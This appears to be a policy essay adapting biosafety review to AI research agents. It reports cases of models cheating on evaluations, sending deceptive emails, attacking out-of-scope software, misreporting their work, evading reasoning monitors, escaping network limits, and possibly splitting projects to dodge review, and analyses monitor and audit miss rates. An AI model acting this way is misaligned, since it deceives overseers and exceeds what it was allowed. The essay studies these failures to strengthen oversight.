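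NIH could relax its early rules because laboratories everywhere used the same weakened strain of *E. coli*, and years of tests on it stayed relevant. AI companies replace their leading models within months. They could copy part of the biologists' approach by choosing a few small, well-studied models as the standard ones for experiments that introduce risky traits. Tests on those models would stay useful for longer, and a small model that escaped would probably do less harm. But a small model may not show the behaviour researchers most need to understand, such as the planning that let OpenAI's agents work together. To study that behaviour, researchers would have to use a capable model, assign its tier on little evidence, and reassess the tier when a new model replaces it.

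## What changes when the researcher is an AI system?

Biosafety committees see most experiments only on paper, so the NIH Guidelines leave a lot to the principal investigator (PI). The system works only if five things are roughly true of her:

1. She assesses the project's risks truthfully.
2. She keeps to the protocol that the committee approved.
3. She reports accidents and violations.
4. Training can improve her work, and penalties can deter her from breaking the rules.
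5. She is not herself the hazard under study.

People don't always satisfy the first four assumptions. Texas A&M took 14 months to report an infection, and did so only after an outside group asked for its records. An AI research agent therefore doesn't have to be a perfect investigator to be acceptable. The fifth assumption holds for almost every biologist but can be plainly false of an AI agent.

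### Judging the risk

An agent could write the first risk assessment for its own experiment, as a principal investigator does. It would have to recognise danger and disclose it, even when that delays the task.

Refusals give some indirect evidence of whether a model recognises danger. The 50 chemistry requests in Section 7 openly asked for more harmful substances, so a sound judge of risk should have refused them all. Lee and colleagues found that DrugAgent, the harness with the largest effect on GPT-5.2, raised the rate of harmful answers to direct requests by 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna and none for GPT-6-Luna. Another harness, STELLA, left the rate unchanged or slightly lower for all four models. Most risk assessments are harder than recognising an openly harmful request, because the danger lies in a side effect or a barrier that nobody has checked. A model can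 also recognise a danger and go ahead anyway.

Disclosure may be the bigger problem. A PI wants her experiment to happen, and training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks could give it a similar bias. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating on a test isn't the same as lying on a hazard form, but the form is also an obstacle to the agent's goal, so a company shouldn't assume that the agent will fill it in honestly.

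A company could accept an agent's warning that an experiment is dangerous but check any claim that it is safe. Software can fill in much of the form without asking the agent, because the computing cluster already records which model will run, which tools it can use and whether it can reach the internet. The purpose of the experiment is harder to verify. Under the current Guidelines, nobody has to check a PI's conclusion that her work is exempt, and that is probably the worst rule to copy for agents.

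### Keeping to the protocol

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise to compare two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. The exercise went beyond its intended limits. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two of the models took 19 actions against real people and organisations, including creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, so they were not 19 independent failures.

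The protocol may have been partly to blame. AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but gave them live internet access so they could download tools. According to OpenAI, AISI didn't explicitly tell the agents how they could and couldn't use that access. A human security tester would probably know not to deceive strangers without being told. Protocols written for people leave out much of what people take for granted, and an agent may not fill the gaps in the same way.

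AISI then switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking and tested whether GPT-6 Astra would do similar things in a simulation that touched no live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope, planting harmful code in a project that other people would rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Clearer instructions helped, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote them to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

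Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A biologist could not claim an out-of-office message as approval for an experiment. This problem is easy to fix by making the automatic answer to an agent's request "no" until a person replies.

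AISI mainly cautions that a model may behave differently once it notices that its surroundings are simulated, so the real-world rate could be lower or higher. OpenAI's usual safeguards are also meant to block this behaviour, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra's ordinary users would see it.

OpenAI's own tests gave more favourable results. OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does, based partly on a simulation that used internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* lists 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol over 54,218 tasks, or about one per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol. In one flagged case Astra used a service's credentials to read staff messages, and in another it bypassed an application's access controls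 to create users in a database.

These findings are compatible with AISI's. OpenAI used everyday coding tasks, while AISI asked models to hack and turned off the safeguards, so a model could easily improve on OpenAI's tasks and get worse on AISI's. The experiments in Tiers 3 and 4 of Section 7 look much more like AISI's, so a company that approved them because its agents behave well on routine code would be relying on the wrong test.

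In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model had trouble staying within scope. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a model that sometimes carried on without asking the user and relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it is difficult to balance persistence against staying within permitted scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Persistence is useful in a researcher, but it may lead an AI agent to treat the limits of its protocol as obstacles to overcome.

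### Reporting accidents

A laboratory usually learns about a dropped tube from the person who dropped it. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, so it would have been a poor source for such reports. The problem continued in the next version, GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November. In safety documentation quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Some omitted obstacles might be trivial, but others might be failed safety checks.

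OpenAI also worries about agents that corrupt the research itself. An agent could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment. This might look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but if nobody caught it, later safety decisions would rest on false results. Biosafety incident reports deal mostly with exposures, releases and broken rules, so they offer little guidance on this problem.

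Companies can record everything an AI agent does and search the records later for incidents they missed, which no laboratory can do. After the break-ins described in Section 6, Anthropic searched its old transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first search flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Texas A&M couldn't have replayed a year of laboratory work to look for missed infections. But Anthropic's search depended on knowing what to look for and on one AI model's reading of other models' transcripts.

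Complete logging is possible, but outsiders often can't see the logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working research systems and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them, but had released the execution traces or random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Developers may keep fuller records privately. Without those records, an outside reviewer has to trust the developer's account, as federal regulators once had to trust Texas A&M's.

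A model's written reasoning is also weaker evidence than a record of its actions. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly when testers instructed them to try, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this in some tests. Separate software can record which files an agent opened and which computers it contacted, whatever the agent wrote about its intentions, but this record is reliable only if the agent can't edit it.

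### Training and penalties

A developer can change the behaviour of every copy of a model at once, whereas a university trains its researchers one at a time and some forget their training. But the change may cause others, as GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence did. Nobody can be sure either that an agent that has learned to pass its safety training will act the same way in a new situation.

A human PI also stays the same person, so her record is some guide to her future conduct. A new model can be worse than its predecessor in some ways a committee would care about, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for that reason. Approval for one version of an agent should therefore lapse when the developer replaces the model, even though NIH's draft would let a human investigator's approval last three years.

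A model may need to be reviewed again even if it has not changed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. The institute concludes that developers should rely less on testing before deployment and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

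Penalties are harder to adapt to AI agents. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose her federal funding, but an agent has no career or grants to lose, and there is no good reason to think the prospect of a ban would deter it as it deters a scientist. Revoking an agent's permissions still protects people, but only by preventing it from repeating the harm.

### The researcher as the hazard

An AI research agent may choose an experiment on a model much like itself and write the safety plan for it. A pathogen may escape a laboratory by accidentally infecting a microbiologist, but it doesn't choose her experiments or write her safety plan. The risks OpenAI describes, as quoted by thezvi, include research agents obtaining credentials or the weights of other models. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement, its category for the risks of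 AI that speeds up AI development.

The assessment has to cover the agent as well as the model it studies. In Section 7's illustration, a routine ablation on a small model with no tools belongs in Tier 1. But if a capable agent writes and runs the code, the agent needs the Tier 2 sandbox, even if the model it studies is harmless. The simplest rule would be to assess the two separately and apply the higher tier.

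A principal investigator normally proposes the containment for her own work, and the committee checks it. This is much riskier when the researcher is an agent, because its proposal may contain a weakness that it could later use. The agent may also learn more about its sandbox than the designers expect. In an experiment it reported in April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, OpenClaw identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. A person or an independent system should therefore set up the sandbox, and the agent shouldn't be able to change it.

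### Permissions that software can enforce

An IBC's approval is a document, so if the committee approves work in flasks, nothing physically stops a researcher with a key from infecting mice that night. A company can build an agent's approval into the computing system, so that the conditions apply even if the agent loses track of them or would otherwise break them. If a reviewer allows ten agents to attack a sealed practice network for six hours, the cluster could prevent an eleventh from starting, block every outside address and end the job when the time runs out.

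Many of the limits that developers now set are only instructions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested prompts that tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working. They also tell it to stop and ask when the scope changes significantly, when it is blocked or when the user has to make a decision, and to check in before doing anything irreversible. The agent has to decide which changes are significant and which steps are irreversible. A principal investigator has much the same discretion when she decides whether to send an amendment to the committee, but she usually has more context and fewer chances to make a mistake in a day.

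Enforced limits can fail too. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. That is much faster than most laboratory investigations, but an agent can do a lot in that time.

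The delay was probably avoidable, since software can stop a run as soon as it raises an alert. OpenAI told two members of Congress around the start of September that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*. Automatic shutdown would waste some computing on false alarms, but that seems acceptable for a Tier 3 experiment, provided that a person has to approve the restart. It would fail if the agent could disable the monitor, a worry that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called "very valid".

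### Agents that direct laboratory biology

Machines were running biology experiments long before today's language models. Ding and colleagues trace the field to the Robot Scientist programme. About two decades ago, it automated the cycle of forming a hypothesis about yeast genes, testing it and interpreting the result. Its machines logged their hypotheses in a form that other software could check. More recent agents, such as CRISPR-GPT and Robin, have proposed biological experiments or treatments to test in a laboratory.

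NIH's rules have no separate category for an AI investigator, so a human PI still registers the work, even if an AI system proposed it. If an agent modified yeast in an automated laboratory, the PI and the institution would be responsible for biosafety, even if the agent chose an experiment whose plan the PI had never read.

A committee could deal with this by approving a range of experiments in advance. For the yeast laboratory, it might list the permitted strains, genes, procedures and culture volumes, and the controller would block any command outside the list. The agent could then work through hundreds of combinations without asking, but it would need approval from the PI and, where necessary, the committee to use a new organism. This may be stricter than present practice, which relies on the PI to notice that she has left the approved range.

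The method works less well for newly designed molecules. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that software can't yet reliably predict whether a designed sequence is harmful. Comparing the sequence with known pathogens catches close relatives but misses designs that don't resemble any of them. A controller could perfectly enforce a rule against listed genes and still let a dangerous new one through. It also identifies the contents of a tube only by the label, so a mislabelled sample would get past it.

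Stopping the agent doesn't make the laboratory safe. A robot arm can halt in a second, but the cultures keep growing and an open dish stays open. Someone trained to work with the organism has to go in and handle the cultures and dishes. The staff who maintain the robots also need that training, for every organism on the approved list, because they are the most likely to be exposed.

The designer and the laboratory may also belong to different organisations. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) predicts that research plans will pass through chains of human scientists and AI agents at several institutions, and calls for new systems to track who is accountable. An agent at a software company might design a bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria), order it from a second company and have a university test it. The university can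 assess its own facilities and staff, but it may know little about why the agent chose the design, and it should be able to refuse the work until somebody explains that choice.

### Who answers for an agent's experiment

The obvious replacement for an accountable PI is a named human sponsor, who would sign the risk assessment and take responsibility for the agent. Feldman and colleagues propose something similar for people who use biological design tools. Research institutions would vouch for their own staff and could sponsor outsiders, and a sponsor's standing would suffer if the outsider misused the tool. A company could apply the same scheme to agents without much change.

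The sponsor could become a scapegoat. One person can't follow what hundreds of agents do in an afternoon, and she may have no way to predict a particular break-in. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for her own decisions, such as giving the agents internet access, ignoring an alert or restarting an evaluation before anyone has found out how an agent escaped. On that basis, the people who restarted OpenAI's tests in July would have had to explain their decision, but an engineer who wrote one of the 898 tasks would not have been liable for the attack on Hugging Face.

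The company makes many of the important decisions, including what deadlines to set, how much monitoring to pay for and how many agents each person supervises. Penalizing the company gives its managers a reason to make these decisions well, and the company can pay for damage that an employee could not. But the threat of losing federal research money wouldn't deter an AI company that receives none. Feldman and colleagues instead propose cutting off access to the tools and having the companies that host them share lists of banned users and institutions. This could work against a customer, but a developer that owns its model can't lose access to it so easily. For developers, the penalty would have to come from a regulator, a court or a contract.

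Withdrawing an agent's permissions is the quickest response to an incident. It needs no finding of fault and could apply to every copy of the agent within minutes. But a developer could get around the withdrawal by releasing a slightly different model under a new name or putting the same model in a new harness. The incident should therefore stay on the record of the model's successors and the sponsor until new tests show that the problem is gone.

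## Who could review experiments run by thousands of AI agents?

A human sponsor can answer for an agent's experiments only if somebody has time to read the plans. Biosafety review is slow even for human researchers. The University of Florida's committee meets about twice a month, and the new federal panel for potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research should review each project within 90 days. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

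If each of those agents proposed one experiment every three days, Anthropic would receive 10,000 proposals a day. A committee that met every two weeks would have 140,000 to review at each meeting. The federal panel would receive another 900,000 during its first 90-day review. The number could be much lower, since some of the agents presumably do ordinary engineering, but no committee could read even a hundredth of these proposals.

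Human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's report on the company's June essay, *When AI builds itself*. Tomašev and colleagues expect the cost of generating a scientific idea to approach zero while the cost of testing it in a laboratory stays high. They are mainly concerned with equipment and money, but reviewers' time is scarce too.

### One day's proposals

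Suppose a company's agents submit 10,000 proposals a day, and 10 of them are high-hazard (Tier 3 or 4 in Section 7). An AI system screens every proposal and refers the suspicious ones to a person. It catches 95% of the high-hazard proposals and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. All these numbers are invented. The number of referrals is

10 × 0.95 + 9,990 × 0.02 = 9.5 + 199.8 ≈ 209 a day

At half an hour each, the referrals take about 105 hours, which is a full day's work for 15 people. The screen also misses one dangerous proposal every two days on average.

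Only about one referral in 22 is actually high-hazard. A reviewer who reads 14 a day will often see no dangerous ones that day, and she may come to expect false alarms. If the reviewers wrongly clear one in ten of the dangerous proposals they see, together they let through almost one a day, more than the screen misses.

The figure of 10 in 10,000 is a guess, but biology offers a rough comparison. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) describes a review in which Gene Godbold and colleagues looked for dangerous experiments among about 20,000 papers that use the phrase "gain of function". Only 15 papers, or 7.5 in 10,000, met the federal criteria at the time. The review covered published papers, not proposals, and much dangerous research doesn't use the phrase. Still, dangerous work can plausibly be this rare even in a field with an alarming name, and a screen for something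 so rare will mostly produce false alarms.

The next table compares four ways of handling the same 10,000 proposals. The stricter screen catches 99% of the dangerous ones but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. The last row assumes that reviewers have already approved classes of experiment covering 9,000 of the harmless proposals.

| Arrangement | Proposals people read each day | Hours of reading | Dangerous proposals the screen misses |
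|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 10,000 | 5,000 | No screen |
| Original screen | 209 | 105 | One every 2 days |
| Stricter screen | 1,009 | 504 | One every 10 days |
| Approved classes, then the stricter screen | 109 | 54 | One every 10 days |

The 105-hour figure is for one person deciding each case, as in NIH's proposal for delegated review of low-risk work. If a committee of five discussed every referral for half an hour, review would take about 523 person-hours a day. The company could send the committee only the nine or ten dangerous referrals, but it would still have to meet for nearly five hours every day.

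The company could also run fewer dangerous experiments. A laboratory has to wait when its committee is busy, and an AI company could start only as many high-hazard experiments as its reviewers can properly review. This would slow its research, and a competitor might not accept the same delay. But reviewers face 10,000 proposals only because the company has chosen to let its agents make that many.

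Tomašev and colleagues want AI scientists to weigh the resources needed to test an idea against its likely value. A company could apply this to review by limiting how many experiments each group of agents can refer to people. The agents would then have a reason to drop weak proposals, but also to describe a dangerous experiment as harmless to avoid using up a referral.

### Approving a class once

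Of the options in the table, class approval saves the most work. Reviewers define a class of experiments, set its conditions, and let any experiment that meets them start without further review. NIH's exemptions for standard laboratory strains work this way, as would the list of permitted yeast experiments suggested in Section 8.

For an AI company, one class might be ablations on three named small models, with no tools or internet access, less than ten hours of computing, and outputs that nobody uses to train another model. If reviewers spend 20 hours on that definition and it covers 1,000 experiments a day for 30 days, the review averages 2.4 seconds per experiment. They can therefore examine the class much more carefully than they could examine each proposal separately.

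A mistake in the definition would also apply to all 30,000 experiments. The last row of the table holds only if the classes contain nothing dangerous. If one of the 10 high-hazard proposals each day fell inside an approved class, the company would miss about one a day, twice as many as it would with the original screen and no classes.

As Section 8 suggests for individual agents, the computing cluster should check the conditions itself, and the approval should lapse when the models change. The approval should also end immediately if an experiment in the class does something unexpected.

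### Letting an AI system do the first reading

Anthropic already uses software to check what its agents do. According to Mint, a monitor checks every action before the agent can carry it out, usually within seconds. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day. A separate system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

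One person could review 50 transcripts a week, which would take 25 hours at half an hour each. But people see only one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and the automated reviewers decide which. The low blocking rate could mean either that the agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor rarely notices when they do, and these would need opposite responses.

A monitor that approves individual actions can't replace a reviewer who approves experiments. Training a model to attack computer networks may consist entirely of ordinary steps, such as copying files, starting a job and saving the result. A reviewer who reads the plan can object to its purpose before any of those steps begin. The monitor is better at catching an agent that departs from a harmless plan.

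An AI reviewer also needs definite criteria. RAND designed its September 2026 criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research with both expert and AI reviewers in mind, and recommends that federal agencies use them in an open decision-making framework. The paper containing them is a working draft that may not have been peer reviewed, and RAND started and funded the project itself. Agreed criteria would be useful even if only people applied them, because experienced reviewers often disagree about how risky a dual-use project is. Nobody can calculate an AI reviewer's error rate without agreement on the right answers.

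Public tests of AI reviewers on real biosafety or ethics protocols are hard to find. In chemistry, Ding and colleagues report that ChemCrow's developers found GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it judged its own work. ChemCrow is a 2023 system that gave a language model chemistry tools. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, so this result is weak evidence of how they would perform, but a company should measure its screen's accuracy before relying on it.

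The company could plant dangerous proposals among the real ones and count how many the screen catches. To be 95% confident that the catch rate is at least 95%, it would need the screen to catch 59 planted proposals out of 59, because a screen with a 95% catch rate would do that only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Reviewing that many extra proposals would take an AI system little effort but would exhaust a committee. The result would apply only to proposals like the planted ones, and the company can't plant a kind of danger it hasn't thought of.

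### Checking a sample afterwards

The new federal panel in Section 4 may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. Suppose a university files ten false ones, and the panel picks each with a 25% chance. The chance that it checks at least one is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

If ten attestations were false and the university audited 25% of all attestations, the policy's upper limit, it would probably check at least one of the false ones. But each of the ten would have a 75% chance of escaping audit, including the one covering the most dangerous project. At an audit rate of 5%, the chance of checking at least one falls to 40%.

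An auditor could check a false attestation without recognising that it is false. If auditors spotted only half of the false ones they read, the 94% would fall to about 74%.

Audits at this rate would be expensive for the AI company. The original screen lets 9,791 proposals a day go ahead without a person reading them. Auditing a quarter of these would take more than 1,200 hours a day, almost 12 times as long as reading the referrals. Auditing 1% would take about 49 hours a day, but the auditors would find a dangerous proposal that the screen had missed only once every 200 days on average. It would make more sense to sample heavily where a mistake would matter most, such as jobs that use capable models or proposals that only just passed the screen.

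Auditors learn more from catching a false statement when the researcher is an AI agent, because the agent's copies share a model and are likely to share the fault. They can also search the records of every copy for the same behaviour within hours, as Anthropic did with its old transcripts after the Hugging Face break-in. With a professor, they would have to look through her other projects by hand.

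Audits suit experiments whose harm would be small or slow. The main intrusion at Hugging Face lasted three days, so an auditor who read the plan a week later would have been too late to prevent it.

### Small risks that add up

Both the screen and the sample treat each proposal separately, which can hide a risk that builds up over many experiments. Suppose each of the company's 10,000 daily experiments had a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, independently of the others. With the $50 million loss from Section 6, the expected harm from one experiment would be $50, far too little to justify a $2,000 review. But the company would run 3.65 million experiments in a year, and the chance that at least one caused serious harm would be

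1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³·⁶⁵⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

Improving the sandbox is a better way to reduce this kind of risk than reading more proposals, because it would make every experiment safer and its cost would be spread over millions of them.

A different problem arises when harmless steps combine into a dangerous project. For example, one agent might collect records of successful attacks on practice networks, a second might train a small model to predict which attacks will work, and a third might use those predictions to reward a capable model during training. Together these steps produce a model that is good at breaking into networks, but on paper they could look like data tidying, a small experiment with no tools and a routine training run.

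The agents may divide a large job into small ones without hiding anything, since that is a normal way to work. They could also collude, which Tomašev and colleagues define as some of the agents in a system secretly working together for their own gain, at the expense of the other agents or the rules. A group that wanted to avoid review could divide a project until each proposal fell below the threshold, like the researcher in Section 6 who splits a $20,000 job to stay under a cost limit.

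Biologists deal with this partly through the investigator's duty to keep reassessing her work (Section 4). That duty relies on one person remembering the whole project, but when agents run the experiments, there may be no one who has seen all the steps.

Software could instead record the models and data each job uses and start each new job in the highest tier of any of its inputs, just as researchers designing an organism consider the highest risk group among its sources. This rule would catch a supposedly routine experiment that used a Tier 3 model's outputs, but it would miss a dangerous combination of Tier 1 inputs. A person should therefore also review the whole project after a set number of linked experiments. Because researchers constantly reuse models and data, more and more work would end up in the high tiers unless reviewers could lower its tier.

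According to Mint, Anthropic designed its monitoring to catch gradual changes across several agents as well as immediate threats. How well it catches gradual changes is harder to test than whether a monitor blocks a single bad command.

### When the agent and the reviewer share a blind spot

The company might catch more dangerous proposals by adding a second AI screen that also misses 5% of them. If the two screens made unrelated mistakes, together they would miss only 0.25%, and one dangerous proposal would get through every 40 days. If the second screen missed everything the first one missed, it would add nothing. If it missed half of those proposals, one would get through every four days.

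If two reviewers are copies of the same model, the second could easily add almost nothing, because both have the same gaps in their knowledge of hazards. If the agent that wrote the proposal also uses that model, it may leave out the same danger the reviewers miss. It might also be good at predicting what wording they will accept. Tomašev and colleagues list "cognitive monoculture" among the present limitations of AI scientists, and the problem applies to AI reviewers too.

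Companies have practical reasons to use their own models anyway. Anthropic had Claude review the transcripts of other Claude models, and METR used mostly OpenAI's models to analyse what OpenAI's agents had done. Sending the records to a competitor's model could expose trade secrets or the details of an attack. A company could avoid this by running another developer's open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own computers. However, that model might be less capable, and developers train their models on much of the same text.

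The company can measure how often two reviewers make the same mistakes by giving both the same planted hazardous proposals and comparing which ones each misses. It can also add checks that don't depend on any model's judgement. For example, a rule that stops every job with both a capable model and an open internet connection will catch some experiments that even a clever reviewer would approve through faulty reasoning.

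### Outside reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company that designs the screen, defines the classes and hires the reviewers is judging its own work. Biosafety committees have the same weakness and include unaffiliated members to reduce it. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to go further by using "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to accept independent assessment.

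Self-reporting is a weak substitute for outside review. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning model behaviour that month and said it would publish such reports regularly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The counts may cover different periods and kinds of incident, and the 80 incidents are an allegation. An outsider with access to the records could help determine which count is more accurate.

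Anthropic has gone further in keeping its promise. *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that METR staff had begun work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

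Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards under a larger agreement. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but an investment of that size gives it a reason to keep the partnership.

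In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on 16 November that its first four assessors were Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's controls. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

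The table compares the terms for three groups of outsiders.

| | Unaffiliated IBC members | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | At least two | Six | Six, for four months |
| Who chose them | The institution | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they see | The protocols before the committee | Most internal systems, with some exclusions | Selected models, data, monitoring records and staff |
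| Announced power to stop an experiment | A vote on the committee | None | None |
| What the public sees | The committee's minutes | METR's reports, with possible redactions | Two reports, with possible redactions |

Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

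According to thezvi, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. thezvi thinks the pilot plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord but falls short of employee-level access. That seems right, because an employee who had to ask before talking to most colleagues would have trouble finding problems.

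### What outside review has produced so far

The most detailed outside report by late November 2026 came from an investigation that began before these promises. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called that investigation separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment. There was no clear sign by late November that either company's embedded programme had published a report.

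METR was willing to disagree with a company that had given it access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR could still state its main conclusions freely. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defends them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other companies speed up.

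By contrast, Anthropic removed nothing from October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), even though older terms let it veto the whole publication. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they probably had fewer secrets to reveal. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence but may also leave them with more that they can't publish.

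None of these teams could read the proposals of thousands of agents. Six people working seven hours each provide 42 hours of review a day, less than half of what the invented company's referrals require. They could do more good by testing the review system. They could plant dangerous proposals without telling the company's reviewers, read a sample of what the screen passed, look for gaps in the approved classes and publish the miss rate.

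If evaluators found that the screen was missing one dangerous proposal in five, they could warn the company and, subject to redactions, the public. But the company would still decide whether to stop the experiments, whereas a biosafety committee can refuse to approve an experiment.
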